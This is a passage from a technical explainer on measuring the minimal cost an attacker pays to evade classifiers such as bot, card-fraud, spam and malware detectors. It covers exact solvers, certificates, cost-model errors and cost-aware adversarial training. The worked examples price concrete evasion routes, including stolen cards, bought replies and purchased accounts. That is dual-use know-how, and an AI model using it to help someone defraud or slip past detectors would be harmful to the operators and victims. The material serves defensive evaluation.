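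Let a, b and m be 1 if the altered account uses automation, a browser or mobile, and 0 otherwise. Let q₃ and q₅ be 1 if it has at least three or at least five replies, and let z be 1 if it meets both conditions for 2 points in the second tree. The program is

minimise 3b + 9m + 6q₃ + 4q₅

subject to

- a + b + m = 1 (exactly one posting method)
- q₅ ≤ q₃ (an account with five replies also has three)
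- z ≥ a − q₅ (automation with fewer than five replies)
- (2 − 3q₃) + (3z − 1) ≤ 0 (the total gets past the detector)
- every variable is 0 or 1

The solver first drops the last condition and allows fractions, which makes the problem easy to solve. The minimum is then $5, for a full switch to a browser and a third of q₃. This looser problem still allows every real evasion, so c* is at least $5.

The solver then tries both values of q₃. With q₃ = 0 there is no solution, and with q₃ = 1 the cost is at least $7. Next it tries both values of b. With b = 1 it finds a real evasion that uses three replies and a browser and costs $9. With b = 0 the cost is at least $7.33, so c* is between $7.33 and $9. The solver then splits on q₅ and finds that no evasion without a browser costs less than $9, so c* is $9.

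This method accepts any cost function that adds up a separate cost for each feature. If the solver proves that the conditions have no solution, no evasion exists (*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, 2019).

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a score above 0 is NP-complete, so the problem is still hard in the worst case. They turn each condition of a logic puzzle into a tree that gives a huge penalty if the condition is false, so finding an input with a positive total score would solve the puzzle.

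The program found exact minima for an ensemble of 1,000 trees, each up to four questions deep, that classified handwritten digits as 2s or 6s. The researchers had trained a second ensemble, of 1,000 trees with a depth of six, to resist evasion. On that one, the program had not finished after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best evasion it found within an hour.

The hardened ensemble ranked first by number of changed pixels, ahead of a support vector machine. But only upper bounds were available for these two models, whereas the ordinary tree ensembles near the bottom had exact minima, so part of the apparent advantage could come from evasions that the search missed.

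### Newer solvers for trees

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed the same program on six datasets, including credit applications and card fraud. They asked the easier question of whether any evasion exists within a fixed l-infinity budget. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. The time grew very quickly with tree depth and the number of trees, and random forests typically took about ten times as long as boosted trees.

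A series of such answers can also narrow down c*. A "yes" at some budget gives an upper bound and a "no" gives a lower bound, so ten questions that each halve the interval shrink it about a thousandfold. But Gerlach and colleagues placed categories on a number line, so the distance between two email domains would depend on the order in which they were listed.

In May 2026, Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared four exact approaches on ten tabular datasets. They say they want to tell people the smallest change that would reverse a decision about them, which is the same optimisation problem as finding the smallest adversarial change. Their own method uses constraint programming. It gives each numeric feature a single variable for the interval it falls into, and repeatedly deletes values that can't be part of any solution.

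For random forests of 100 trees, each up to five questions deep, constraint programming took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds to prove the minimum, depending on the dataset. A mixed-integer program took 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. Those forests average the confidence of their trees. For forests in which each tree casts one vote instead, a method based on logical satisfiability was fastest. Constraint programming and the mixed-integer program both proved the minimum for more than 99% of inputs within 15 minutes per input.

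These two methods also maintain upper and lower bounds on the minimum cost as they run, so an evaluator who stops early still has a range that contains it. Both allow a different cost for changing each feature, and constraint programming can also assign different costs to increases and decreases. However, the experiments used l0, l1 and l2 distances, and the researchers leave it to future work to handle costs that depend on several features at once.

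An optional setting requires the altered record to look like ordinary data. Without this setting, between 18% and 96% of the minimal changes produced such a record, depending on the dataset. The requirement is sensible for advice to loan applicants, but evaluators should be careful with it because excluding possible changes can only raise the minimum. The result is therefore no longer a lower bound on the change needed by a fraudster who is willing to submit an odd-looking record.

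An evaluator with thousands of inputs can also do most of the computation in advance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that builds a geometric index of a tree ensemble once and then finds the minimum for each input within milliseconds.

### Certificates from random noise

Exact methods don't scale to large neural networks, so an evaluator needs a kind of proof that takes less computation. One option is to certify a continuous ball that also contains impossible records. This gives a valid lower bound on the minimum, but the bound can be far too low, as the factors of 26 and 486 in the bot experiment showed.

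Randomized smoothing, described earlier for images, can also work directly on discrete records. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) develops a version that makes copies of a record and randomly changes some features in each. The certificate applies to the classifier's most common answer over these noisy copies, so the operator has to classify records this way in practice and accept any loss of accuracy from the noise.

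Suppose all features are yes-or-no and the noise flips each one with probability 0.2. The base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of an account as bots. Could an attacker bring this below 50% by changing one feature?

The noise gives the changed feature its original value in 80% of the copies of the original account, but in only 20% of the copies of the altered one. We don't know which copies the classifier labels as bots, so we assume the worst case, where they are the copies that become rarest after the attacker's change. The table counts copies toward the 90% starting with those that become rarest.

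| Features the attacker changes | Their values in the noisy copy | Share of original copies | Share of altered copies | "Bot" labels, original | "Bot" labels, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Original | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| One | Changed | 20% | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Two | Both original | 64% | 4% | 64% | 4% |
| Two | One of each | 32% | 32% | 26% | 26% |
| Two | Both changed | 4% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

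After one change, at least 20% + 40% = 60% of the copies still get the label "bot", so the decision doesn't change. After two changes, the guaranteed share is only 4% + 26% = 30%. The certificate therefore proves that an attacker needs at least two changes, but not that two are enough, because the real classifier may be much better than the worst case. If 99% of the original copies had the label "bot", the same calculation would prove that the attacker needs at least three.

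The operator has to estimate these percentages from a sample. Even if all 1,000 sampled copies get the label "bot", the operator can only be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 99.3%, and the certificate holds with the same 99.9% confidence.

Flipping every entry with the same probability works badly for data that are mostly zeros. If an email contains 20 of 1,000 listed words, a flip probability of 0.2 removes four words on average and adds 196 others, so most of the words in the result are noise. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses separate probabilities for adding and removing entries. The method can then certify robustness to additions and deletions separately, which is useful when attackers can add words or packets but can't remove any.

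### Certificates for sequences

Inserting one byte near the start of a program file shifts all the later bytes, so comparing the two versions position by position would count thousands of changes. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one byte sequence into the other, so it counts the inserted byte as one change.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to edits by randomly deleting each byte of a file with probability d. If an attacker inserts r bytes, this noise removes all of them with probability d^r, leaving an ordinary noisy copy of the original file. The same reasoning works for substitutions and deletions, so r edits can lower the share of noisy copies that get the right label by at most 1 − d^r.

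With d = 0.97 and 95% of the copies labelled malicious, 19 edits can lower that share by at most 44 percentage points, to 51%. The certificate therefore proves that an attacker needs at least 20 edits. It can't prove a higher minimum, because with 20 edits the guaranteed share falls below half. But appending 20 unused bytes to a program may take almost no effort, so a large certified distance can still mean a small certified cost.

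### From counts to prices

These noise-based certificates bound the number of changes, and few methods outside linear models and trees certify prices directly. An evaluator can convert a count into a lower bound on c* by assuming that the attacker makes the cheapest changes. If a certificate proves that at least k features must change, c* is at least the sum of the k lowest prices.

For the card payments, a proof that one change isn't enough gives a lower bound of $0.10 + $0.20 = $0.30. A proof that two changes aren't enough raises the bound almost 70-fold, to $20.30, because the fraudster then also needs a new card. If the true minimum is $20.20, for a new card and a new email address, the best possible certificate on the number of changes still gives a lower bound of only $0.30.

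## What if the attacker's prices or options are guessed wrong?

A search or a certificate bounds c* only for the attacker described by the evaluator's cost model. This model usually assumes that the list of possible changes is complete, that no price is higher than what the attacker really pays, and that the prices of separate changes add up. Some mistakes in the model are harmless, but others make a weak detector look secure.

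### Where the prices come from

Kireev and colleagues state costs in dollars and let them depend on the direction of a change and the starting value. For categories, they use a table of prices for switching between values, and require only that keeping the current value costs nothing.

In such a table, an indirect route between two values can cost less than a direct switch. Suppose switching from automation to mobile costs $9, but switching from automation to a browser costs $3 and from a browser to mobile costs $4. The attacker can then reach mobile for $7. A graph search finds this route because it adds up the prices along the way, but a formula that uses one price per feature from the table would give $9. To avoid this, the evaluator can first replace each price with the cost of the cheapest route between the two values.

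The evidence behind the prices varies a lot, even within one study. For the home loans, Kireev and colleagues assume an attacker pays $0.10 to apply on a different weekday, $10 for a new phone number and $100 to put a car in someone else's name until the lender has decided. They took the $10 from the price of SIM cards on darknet markets, but chose $1,000 for a fake diploma "for the sake of an example". They also assume that changing an applicant's family status costs $1,000.

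### Which mistakes are safe

Suppose the list contains every change the attacker can make, and every assumed price is at or below the true one. The attacker's cheapest real evasion costs c*. Every change in it is on the list, so the search considers it too, and at the assumed prices it costs c* or less. The search returns the cheapest evasion it can find on the list, so

computed minimum ≤ assumed cost of the cheapest real evasion ≤ c*

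The computed minimum is therefore a valid lower bound. Kireev and colleagues use this to argue that defenders need only prices that are low enough, not perfect estimates.

Listing changes that the attacker can't make is also safe, because extra options can only lower the computed minimum. Leaving out a change that the attacker can make has the same effect as giving it an infinite price, so the computed minimum may be too high.

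A second result covers prices that may be wrong in either direction. Suppose the list is correct and every assumed price is between 1/k and k times the true price. The cheapest real evasion then costs at most k × c* at the assumed prices, so the computed minimum is at most k × c*. The evasion that the search returns really costs at most k times the computed minimum, and c* can't be higher than the cost of a real evasion. So

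c*/k ≤ computed minimum ≤ k × c*

If every price is within a factor of 2 of its true value, a computed minimum of $11 means that c* is between $5.50 and $22. This range holds however many changes the attacker makes, because a sum of prices that are each off by at most a factor of 2 is also off by at most a factor of 2.

We can be less sure which evasion is the cheapest. The search may overprice the best evasion by a factor of k and underprice another by the same factor, so the one it picks may cost up to k² times the true minimum. An operator who uses the result to decide what to repair could easily repair the wrong thing.

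### Wrong prices on the bot detector

The bot detector's minimum of $11 is based on assumed prices of $2 for a reply, $3 for a switch to a browser and $9 for a switch to mobile. The table shows the true minimum if one of these assumptions is wrong.

| What is really the case | Cheapest evasion | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed prices are right | Browser, four replies | $11 |
| A switch to a browser costs $10 | Six replies | $12 |
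| A switch to mobile costs $4 | Mobile, two replies | $8 |
| A reply costs $1 | Six replies | $6 |
| A seller offers an old account with ten replies for $5 | Buy that account | $5 |

In the second row, the evaluator priced a browser too low, so $11 is still a valid lower bound. It isn't valid in the last three rows. In the last row, the evaluator left out an option instead of mispricing one, and no factor k bounds the resulting error. If the seller charged only 10 cents for the old account, the true minimum would be 10 cents.

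Not every price has to be accurate. Switching to mobile must be combined with two replies, so this is the cheapest evasion only if the switch itself costs less than $7. An evaluator who is confident that the switch costs at least $7 doesn't need to know whether it costs $9 or $90. Calculating such thresholds shows which prices need more research.

If the evaluator can give only a range for each price, two searches are enough to bound the minimum cost c*, one at the lowest prices and one at the highest. Suppose a reply costs $1 to $3, a switch to a browser $3 to $5, and a switch to mobile $5 to $12. At the lowest prices, the minimum is $6, for six replies. At the highest, it is $17, for a switch to a browser and four replies. So c* is between $6 and $17, provided the list of options is complete.

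Using an average price instead of a range makes a detector look too strong. Suppose half of all attackers can switch to mobile for $4 and the other half pay $14. At the average price of $9, the computed minimum cost of evasion is $11. The actual minimum is $8 for the first group and $11 for the second, an average of $9.50. Using the average price can't make the detector look too weak, because each attacker chooses the evasion that is cheapest at their own prices.

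### The 2018 dollar-cost experiment

Kulynych and colleagues deliberately kept prices low in the dollar version of their Twitter experiment, where the attacker could only buy tweets, replies, likes and retweets, by charging for just enough to reach the bottom of the new bracket. For example, if an account has 30 replies and the next bracket starts at 40, moving up costs $20, even if the attacker would end up buying more than ten replies.

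They again looked for both basic evasions and high-confidence ones, with the same 75% threshold.

| Evasion | Accounts that have one | Lowest minimum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70% | $0.02 | $35.7 | $281.6 |
| High-confidence | 19% | $3.8 | $57.6 | $218.2 |

The highest cost is lower for the harder goal because each row covers only the accounts that have an evasion. A harder goal can't make any single account cheaper to disguise, but the accounts that were most expensive to disguise have no evasion that meets it, so they are missing from the second row. That row covers only about eight of the 41 accounts in the test. Accounts with a predicted bot probability of at least 80% rarely had even a basic evasion.

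Some of the costs are probably far too low. One feature is the average number of likes per tweet, and raising it by 1 on an account with 500 tweets takes 500 likes, or $12.50. From their description, Kulynych and colleagues seem to multiply the change in the average by the price of one like, which gives 2.5 cents. Underestimating costs keeps a lower bound valid but makes it looser.

The short list of options is a more serious problem. The account mentioned earlier got past the detector by dropping some posting apps and moving up a bracket in favourites. Neither change is on the dollar list, although dropping an app may cost almost nothing. The 30% of accounts without an evasion therefore can't be disguised by buying these four services, but some may be easy to disguise in other ways.

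The prices are also from 2018, though Kireev and colleagues still listed the same four in 2023. A language model can now write a reply for a fraction of a cent, so $2 is probably much too high for an attacker who doesn't need a human writer. If tweets and replies now cost a hundredth of what they did and the other prices haven't changed, the average minimum cost for the same accounts could be from about $0.36 to $35.70.

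### Prices that don't add up

Most cost models are separable, which means that the total is a sum of independent prices, one for each changed feature:

c(x, x') = c₁(x₁, x'₁) + c₂(x₂, x'₂) + … + cₘ(xₘ, x'ₘ)

(Research on strategic classification uses "separable" for a different property and calls a sum like this "decomposable", as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* does.)

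This assumption still holds when there is a bulk discount on one feature, such as ten replies for $15 instead of $20, because c₁ can be any function of the old and new values. It fails when the discount is on a bundle of different features. If a seller offers a switch to mobile and two replies together for $10, the bot's owner can get past the detector for $10, but a separable model with correct individual prices still gives a minimum of $11.

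Substitutes cause a similar error. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or "claerance" instead of "clearance". Suppose deleting "money" would ruin an advertisement and cost the spammer $10 in lost sales, while adding a word costs $1. A separable model adds these costs, so it puts the cost of replacing "money" with "cash" at $11. The real cost is about $1, because the advertisement still works. Attackers can make similar substitutions in malicious scripts, since several Unix commands can display or copy a file.

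To model feature substitution, Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable features into classes and count only the lowest-cost substitution within each class. They simulated attacks on spam filters trained on the Enron emails, a public collection of company mail. Substitution made the cost of evasion much lower than under the separable model, and the difference grew with the size of the classes. Filters that use few words are especially vulnerable, because many substitutes are words they don't check. Filters needed more words to reach their lowest error when attacked than when not attacked. One of their remedies is to treat each class as a single feature, so that replacing "money" with "cash" doesn't change the filter's input.

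Some features can't change independently. A new tweet with no likes lowers an account's average likes per tweet, so a bot's owner who buys tweets may also have to buy likes. Kireev and colleagues avoid features with such dependencies for simplicity. A transformation graph can represent these dependencies, as with the loan instalment, but the evaluator has to know how the features are connected.

Attackers can also pay for a method once and use it many times. Suppose a $30 program can make any number of accounts appear to post from a phone. The owner of one account would pay $34 for the program and two replies, so the $11 evasion is still cheaper. The owner of a thousand accounts would pay $30 + 1,000 × $4 = $4,030, compared with $11,000 for a thousand separate evasions. The program is worth buying for five accounts or more. Adding up the minimal costs of individual accounts can therefore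 greatly overstate the cost of a campaign.

These savings are dangerous for an evaluator because the sum of the separate prices then overstates the attacker's cost. If changes cost more together than separately, the sum is too low but is still a valid lower bound. An evaluator who suspects savings but can't estimate them can use the price of the most expensive single change as a cautious bound, as long as a bundle never costs less than its most expensive item. For a payment that needs a new device, email address and card, this bound is $20, compared with $20.30 for the sum. The bound is useless for evasions that consist of many small purchases, and it fails for the spammer, who pays less to replace "money" than to delete it.

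### Choosing a classifier when costs are unknown

So far the classifier has been fixed, and the evaluator has wanted to know how much it costs to evade. Strategic classification deals with a harder problem, in which the operator has to choose a classifier knowing that people will adapt to it. In that setting, it is no longer safe to assume that prices are low.

Suppose a lender's good applicants have a credit score of 60 and its bad ones have a score of 50. A loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and each can raise their score for $100 a point without changing how likely they are to repay. Nobody will pay $1,000 or more, so nobody will raise their score by 10 points or more. The lender can therefore set the cut-off at 65. Good applicants will pay $500 to reach it, but bad applicants won't pay the $1,500 they would need.

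If a point really costs $50, bad applicants can reach 65 for $750, and the lender accepts everyone. A cautious lender might assume that price and set the cut-off at 75. But if a point really costs $100, good applicants would have to pay $1,500 to reach it, so the lender rejects everyone.

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) study an operator who has only one chance to choose a linear classifier, where costs are functions of a weighted norm. For any two such costs with different weights, they construct a population in which each cost has a perfect classifier, but any classifier that is perfect under one cost is at best as accurate as random guessing under the other. They also explain that assuming deliberately low prices can fail because some people whom the classifier wrongly rejects correct the error by changing their features, which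 benefits the operator.

They constructed that population to be as bad as possible, so they also analysed a more ordinary case, two bell-shaped groups of equal size. If the groups are far enough apart for 99.9% accuracy when the operator knows the cost, their formula gives an accuracy of about 75% when the operator's estimate of how far people can move is off by half the distance between the groups' centres. Errors in the lowest prices matter most. With $1,000 to spend, someone can buy 1,000 units at $1 but only 500 at $2. At $100, the same $1 error only changes the number of units from 10 to 9.9.

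The proposed remedy is to choose the classifier that does best under the worst cost in a set of plausible costs. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, suggested this for costs close to an estimate, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld gave algorithms that provably approach the best possible result for their training objective. In the example, if a point costs between $80 and $120, any cut-off from 62.5 to 68.3 separates the two groups at every price, but no cut-off does so if the range is $50 to $100. The set has to be wide enough to contain the true cost but no wider than necessary.

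These results don't carry over directly to fraud or bots because they rely on norms, which rule out one-way prices. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also assume that everyone faces the same unknown cost. Some evidence suggests that misjudging the attacker is less harmful in practice than in the worst case. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) tested training methods for spam filters and digit classifiers and found them robust to errors in the model of the attacker.

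### Learning the costs by watching people respond

An operator who can change the classifier repeatedly may be able to learn the costs from how people respond. But *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) points out that a mistake can come from either a bad classifier or a bad estimate of the costs, and the operator may not be able to tell which.

People also differ in their ability to change their features. A wealthy student can afford to retake an admissions test more often than a poor one, and the college doesn't know how often each can retake it. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies an operator choosing from a list of classifiers, one of which makes no mistakes even after people adapt. In the easiest version, the operator sees each person's original features before choosing a classifier and their altered features afterwards.

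An unknown budget is much easier to deal with than an unknown list of options. If each person can move anywhere within some distance of their starting point, and the operator knows how to measure distance but not each person's limit, every mistake can rule out half of the remaining candidates, so with 1,000 candidates the operator makes at most about ten mistakes. If people's options can have any shape, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, and the operator may do little better than trying them one by one.

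The costs may also change in response to the classifier. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Bot detectors could similarly change the price of replies. A surge in demand might raise the price, or lower it by attracting cheaper suppliers.

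Alhanouti and colleagues model an operator who chooses one classifier now and another later, knowing only a range for how the first choice will affect the later costs of changing features. In their model, changing one feature can also affect the cost of changing another. In experiments with synthetic data and data based on college admissions, an operator who accounted for these effects accepted somewhat worse results at first in return for better ones later. The later results improved partly because the first classifier shifted future costs in a way that made gaming harder.

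### Guessed prices and guessed distances

The obvious objection to minimal adversarial cost is that the prices are guesses. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their defences is that they depend on estimates of the attacker's costs, budget and gains. They reply that norm-bounded evaluation also needs domain knowledge, because somebody has to decide how large a change to allow.

A norm-bounded evaluation of a table also requires guessing the budget ε and the scaling of the columns. The scaling implicitly sets the relative prices of changing different columns. In the earlier lending example, it made 8 years of age equivalent to $50,000 of income. Reporting robust accuracy at every budget removes the need to guess ε but leaves these relative prices unchanged. Similarly, multiplying every price in a cost model by the same number only rescales the curve of robustness against budget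 along the budget axis, while changing the relative prices can change which evasion is cheapest.

A price is also easier to check than a distance. Someone who doubts that a new payment card costs a fraudster $20 can look at current darknet listings. There is no similar way to check whether fraudsters are limited to an l2 distance of 0.5 on scaled features, because that distance doesn't correspond to anything they buy or do.

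This advantage depends on somebody checking the prices. The $1,000 price for a diploma has no more evidence behind it than an arbitrary ε, and a result in dollars can look more precise than it is. Prices also go out of date, whereas an l2 budget of 0.5 keeps its meaning as long as the scaling doesn't change, which makes it convenient for comparing models. A dated price list with a range for each price is better for estimating what an attacker would pay, because readers can replace any price they disagree with and run the search again.

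Neither approach protects against an option that nobody thought of. A norm ball includes some small unlisted changes, but it leaves out large ones such as buying a different account. Looking up prices doesn't help, since an evaluator can only look up the price of a change already on the list. To find missing changes, the evaluator needs evidence of what attackers do, such as records of past fraud or the services that sellers advertise.

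## Can training make evasion unprofitable?

A minimal evasion cost of $11 deters a fraudster who would gain $10 but not one who would gain $200. An evaluator therefore has to compare cost and gain for each input, because accuracy at a single budget may not show whether evasion is profitable.

Suppose a fraudster wants to get two payments past a detector, one of $10 and one of $200. Disguising either payment from detector A costs $20. Disguising them from detector B costs $11 for the small payment and $201 for the large one. At a budget of $15, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B only 50%. But the fraudster can make a profit of $180 on the large payment against A, and no profit on either payment against B.

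### A budget for each input

Kireev and colleagues define a utility-bounded attacker, who goes ahead only if the utility of the attack (its gain minus its cost) is at least τ, the desired profit. If altering the input doesn't alter the gain, g(x), this condition becomes a limit on the cost:

c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ

Each input therefore has its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least $50 (τ = $50) can spend up to $150 on disguising a $200 payment, and ignores payments below $50. A fraudster who accepts breaking even (τ = 0) can spend the whole $200.

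Dalvi and colleagues used this comparison in 2004. Their spammer disguises a message only if the minimal cost is less than the gain. The gain is the difference in value to the spammer between a message that gets through and one that is caught, so it includes any penalty the spammer avoids.

They also give a quick test that compares the gain from an attack with a lower bound on its cost, which can rule out the attack without a search. For the bot detector, this bound is A*'s starting estimate of $9, so an owner who would gain less than $9 has no reason to attempt evasion.

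Dalvi and colleagues then worked out how a spam filter should respond to a spammer who follows this rule, and found that the resulting filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But they assumed that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to anticipate the attack.

### Deleting every changeable feature

The simplest way to make evasion unprofitable is to have the detector ignore every feature that attackers can change. Attackers then cannot affect its decision, so c* is infinite for every fraud it catches. Kireev and colleagues use this as a baseline by setting those features to zero in training and testing.

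| Accuracy | Twitter bots | Card payments (IEEECIS) | Home loans (HomeCredit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Changeable features deleted | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

Deleting features lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on the Twitter bot data, so Kireev and colleagues thought training couldn't produce a better defence and didn't try it. On the home loan data, deletion leaves only five of the 33 features, and the resulting model is barely better than guessing.

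Another defence is worth using only if it is more accurate than this baseline. The more information the changeable features add, the easier the baseline is to beat. The baseline also treats every changeable feature as if changing it cost nothing. For example, it deletes the type of payment card, which is useful evidence when a new card costs $20, because a fraudster making a $10 payment would lose money by buying one.

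Deleting features protects only against changes on the evaluator's list. If attackers can also change a feature that the evaluator considered fixed, the model may rely on that feature more heavily after the deletion.

### Turning prices back into a norm

Adversarial training keeps the changeable features but teaches the model to rely on them less. It needs a new attack on each record in every pass through the data, and finding even one evasion is slow when the records are discrete and each change has a cost. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues put the time for graph search at 1 to 10 seconds per record. At that rate, one pass through 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days, and training can need hundreds of passes.

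Projected gradient descent is much faster, but it needs a continuous region that it can easily move back into after each step. Kireev and colleagues therefore surround the affordable records with a weighted l1 ball. For a categorical feature, they replace the real price of a switch with

relaxed cost = price of the cheapest switch × ½ × ‖x' − x‖1

where x and x' are one-hot rows. A real switch has an l1 size of 2, so the half cancels it and the relaxed cost equals the price of the cheapest switch. The total adds up the relaxed costs of all features. Since it is never higher than the real cost, the ball contains every change the attacker can afford. A norm thus returns as a computational tool, with weights that come from prices and a radius in dollars.

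Suppose the email domain in a payment record can be gmail.com, yahoo.com, earthlink.net or rr.com. The fraudster starts with gmail.com, encoded as (1, 0, 0, 0). In the prices that Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues collected, a yahoo.com address costs $0.12, while an earthlink.net address requires an internet subscription that costs about $50. New users can't get an rr.com address.

| New domain | Encoded row | Real price | Relaxed cost |
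|---|---|---|---|
| yahoo.com | (0, 1, 0, 0) | $0.12 | $0.12 × ½ × 2 = $0.12 |
| earthlink.net | (0, 0, 1, 0) | $50 | $0.12 |
| rr.com | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Impossible | $0.12 |

With a budget of $1, the fraudster can afford only the switch to yahoo.com, but the ball contains all three switches. This errs on the safe side, because a model that withstands every point in the ball also withstands every affordable change. But it also makes the model less accurate. Fraudsters can't get an rr.com address, so having one is good evidence that a payment is legitimate, and the training teaches the model to disregard it.

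The ball also contains points that aren't records. A real switch moves the entries in a row by a total of 2, but at $0.12 a switch, a budget of $1 allows a total movement of 1/(0.12 × ½), or about 16.7. Some of the training is therefore wasted on rows such as (1, 16, 0, 0), which an attacker couldn't produce at any price.

In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues gave every switch within a categorical feature the same price, such as $0.20 for any new email domain. Using the lowest price therefore introduced no error, but the impossible points remained.

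The same method works for a utility-bounded attacker once the trainer replaces the fixed radius with max(0, g(x) − τ). Records worth less than the desired profit τ then go into training unaltered, and the most valuable records get the largest perturbation balls.

### Profits before and after training

Kireev and colleagues measured the attacker's gain as the amount of the payment or loan. Against undefended models, attacks with a fixed budget earned an average of about $10 to $125 per successful card fraud, depending on the model, and $400,000 to $600,000 per home loan. Nearly all the records in the card data could evade the neural network TabNet. The attacks' success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression, but that model was only 62% accurate before any attack.

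They then trained TabNet in two ways. Cost-bounded training gives every record the same budget, and utility-bounded training gives each record its own.

When the attacker also had a fixed budget, cost-bounded training worked on both datasets as long as the attacker spent no more than the trainer had assumed. It failed when the trainer's assumption was far too low, for example $10 when the attacker had $1,000. On the card data, training with a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that deleting the changeable features worked better. This makes sense because all three possible changes together cost $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can make all of them, and the model has to ignore the same features that the baseline deletes.

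Utility-bounded training also worked as designed on the card data, where attackers succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the margin τ used in training. Any combination of changes costs at most $20.30, so a fraudster whose payment exceeds τ by more than that can make any of them and still keep a profit above τ. The margin therefore mainly determines which payments the training protects.

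On the home loan dataset, training with a margin of $1 million reduced the attacks' success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. But the smallest margin Kireev and colleagues tried on this dataset was $300,000, and training with that margin is designed to stop only attacks that would earn at least $300,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training can make loan fraud unprofitable.

The two kinds of training differed most when the trainer had misjudged what the attacker wanted. Utility-bounded training still helped against attackers with a fixed budget. On the loan data, cost-bounded training did little against attackers who cared about profit, and training with a budget of $4,000 raised their average profit above what they made from the undefended model. Such an attacker who would gain $500,000 from a loan and is content to break even can spend 125 times that budget.

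The higher average may exaggerate the harm because, like the average costs discussed earlier, it covers only successful attacks. A defence that stops only the least profitable attacks raises this average even though it lowers the attacker's total profit. Averaging over all attempted frauds, and counting abandoned ones as zero profit, would avoid this problem.

At equal accuracy, utility-bounded training consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit. Neither method was consistently better against attackers with a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend utility-bounded training when the operator doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

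### When the attacker can raise the gain

The budget g(x) − τ is based on a gain that the attacker can't change, but a fraudster can often choose the amount of a payment. Kireev and colleagues tested this on the card data by letting attackers raise the amount at a cost of $1 per extra dollar. Both kinds of training still improved robustness, but a stricter profit margin in utility-bounded training no longer reliably gave a more robust model. They suggest this is because the gain was treated as fixed during training.

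The test is mild because raising a payment costs the attacker $1 per extra dollar. A higher amount therefore brings no extra profit, and the attacker benefits only if it helps the payment get past the detector. Someone using a stolen card doesn't pay $1,800 to raise a payment from $200 to $2,000. If raising the amount is nearly free, the attacker's budget grows with the new amount, and training based on the original $200 protects the payment only against attacks much smaller than the attacker can afford.

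### Robust embeddings for categories

Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues fix both weaknesses of the relaxed ball by keeping a separate price for every switch and requiring the entries of each encoded category to be at least zero and add up to 1. With a budget of $1, an attacker can then move the email feature fully to yahoo.com but only a fiftieth of the way to earthlink.net, to (0.98, 0, 0.02, 0). After each gradient step, the program alternates between restoring valid entries and restoring the budget until both conditions hold. At every budget they tried, training this way gave better accuracy than training with the relaxed ball, both with and without attacks.

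The method needs gradients, which decision trees don't have. To protect trees as well, the researchers train a neural network to represent each category by an embedding, a short list of numbers. They alternate between training the rest of the network on ordinary records and training the embeddings on attacked ones. Categories that attackers can easily swap should end up with similar embeddings.

A tree can still split between two embeddings that are almost identical, so the program merges those that are close together. If it merged gmail.com and yahoo.com, for example, switching between them wouldn't change a tree's prediction. Developers can then train trees on the merged embeddings with ordinary software. For one tree-based model, merging raised accuracy under attack from 48% to 71%, while merging random embeddings didn't help.

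The table shows accuracy before and after adding robust embeddings for two tree-based models, random forests and LightGBM.

| Data and attacker's budget | Model | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% → 81.0% | 48.0% → 81.0% |
| Card payments, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2% → 79.3% | 53.9% → 78.5% |
| Credit applications, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% → 65.8% | 42.8% → 65.8% |
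| Credit applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1% → 68.1% | 49.2% → 67.5% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% → 73.4% | 55.2% → 66.7% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1% → 79.6% | 69.9% → 72.5% |

On the card payments, the random forest loses 2.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, and attacks with a budget of $10 no longer reduce its accuracy. This is partly because the budget is too small to buy a stolen card, which costs at least $20, so the forest can still safely rely on the type of card.

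On the simulated purchases, LightGBM's accuracy falls by 3.5 points without an attack and rises by 2.6 points under one. If the operator cares only about accuracy, this trade is worthwhile only if attacks like these are under way more than 57% of the time. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a small drop in accuracy can cost more than the attacks would, and suggest that future work weigh the two with a utility-based approach.

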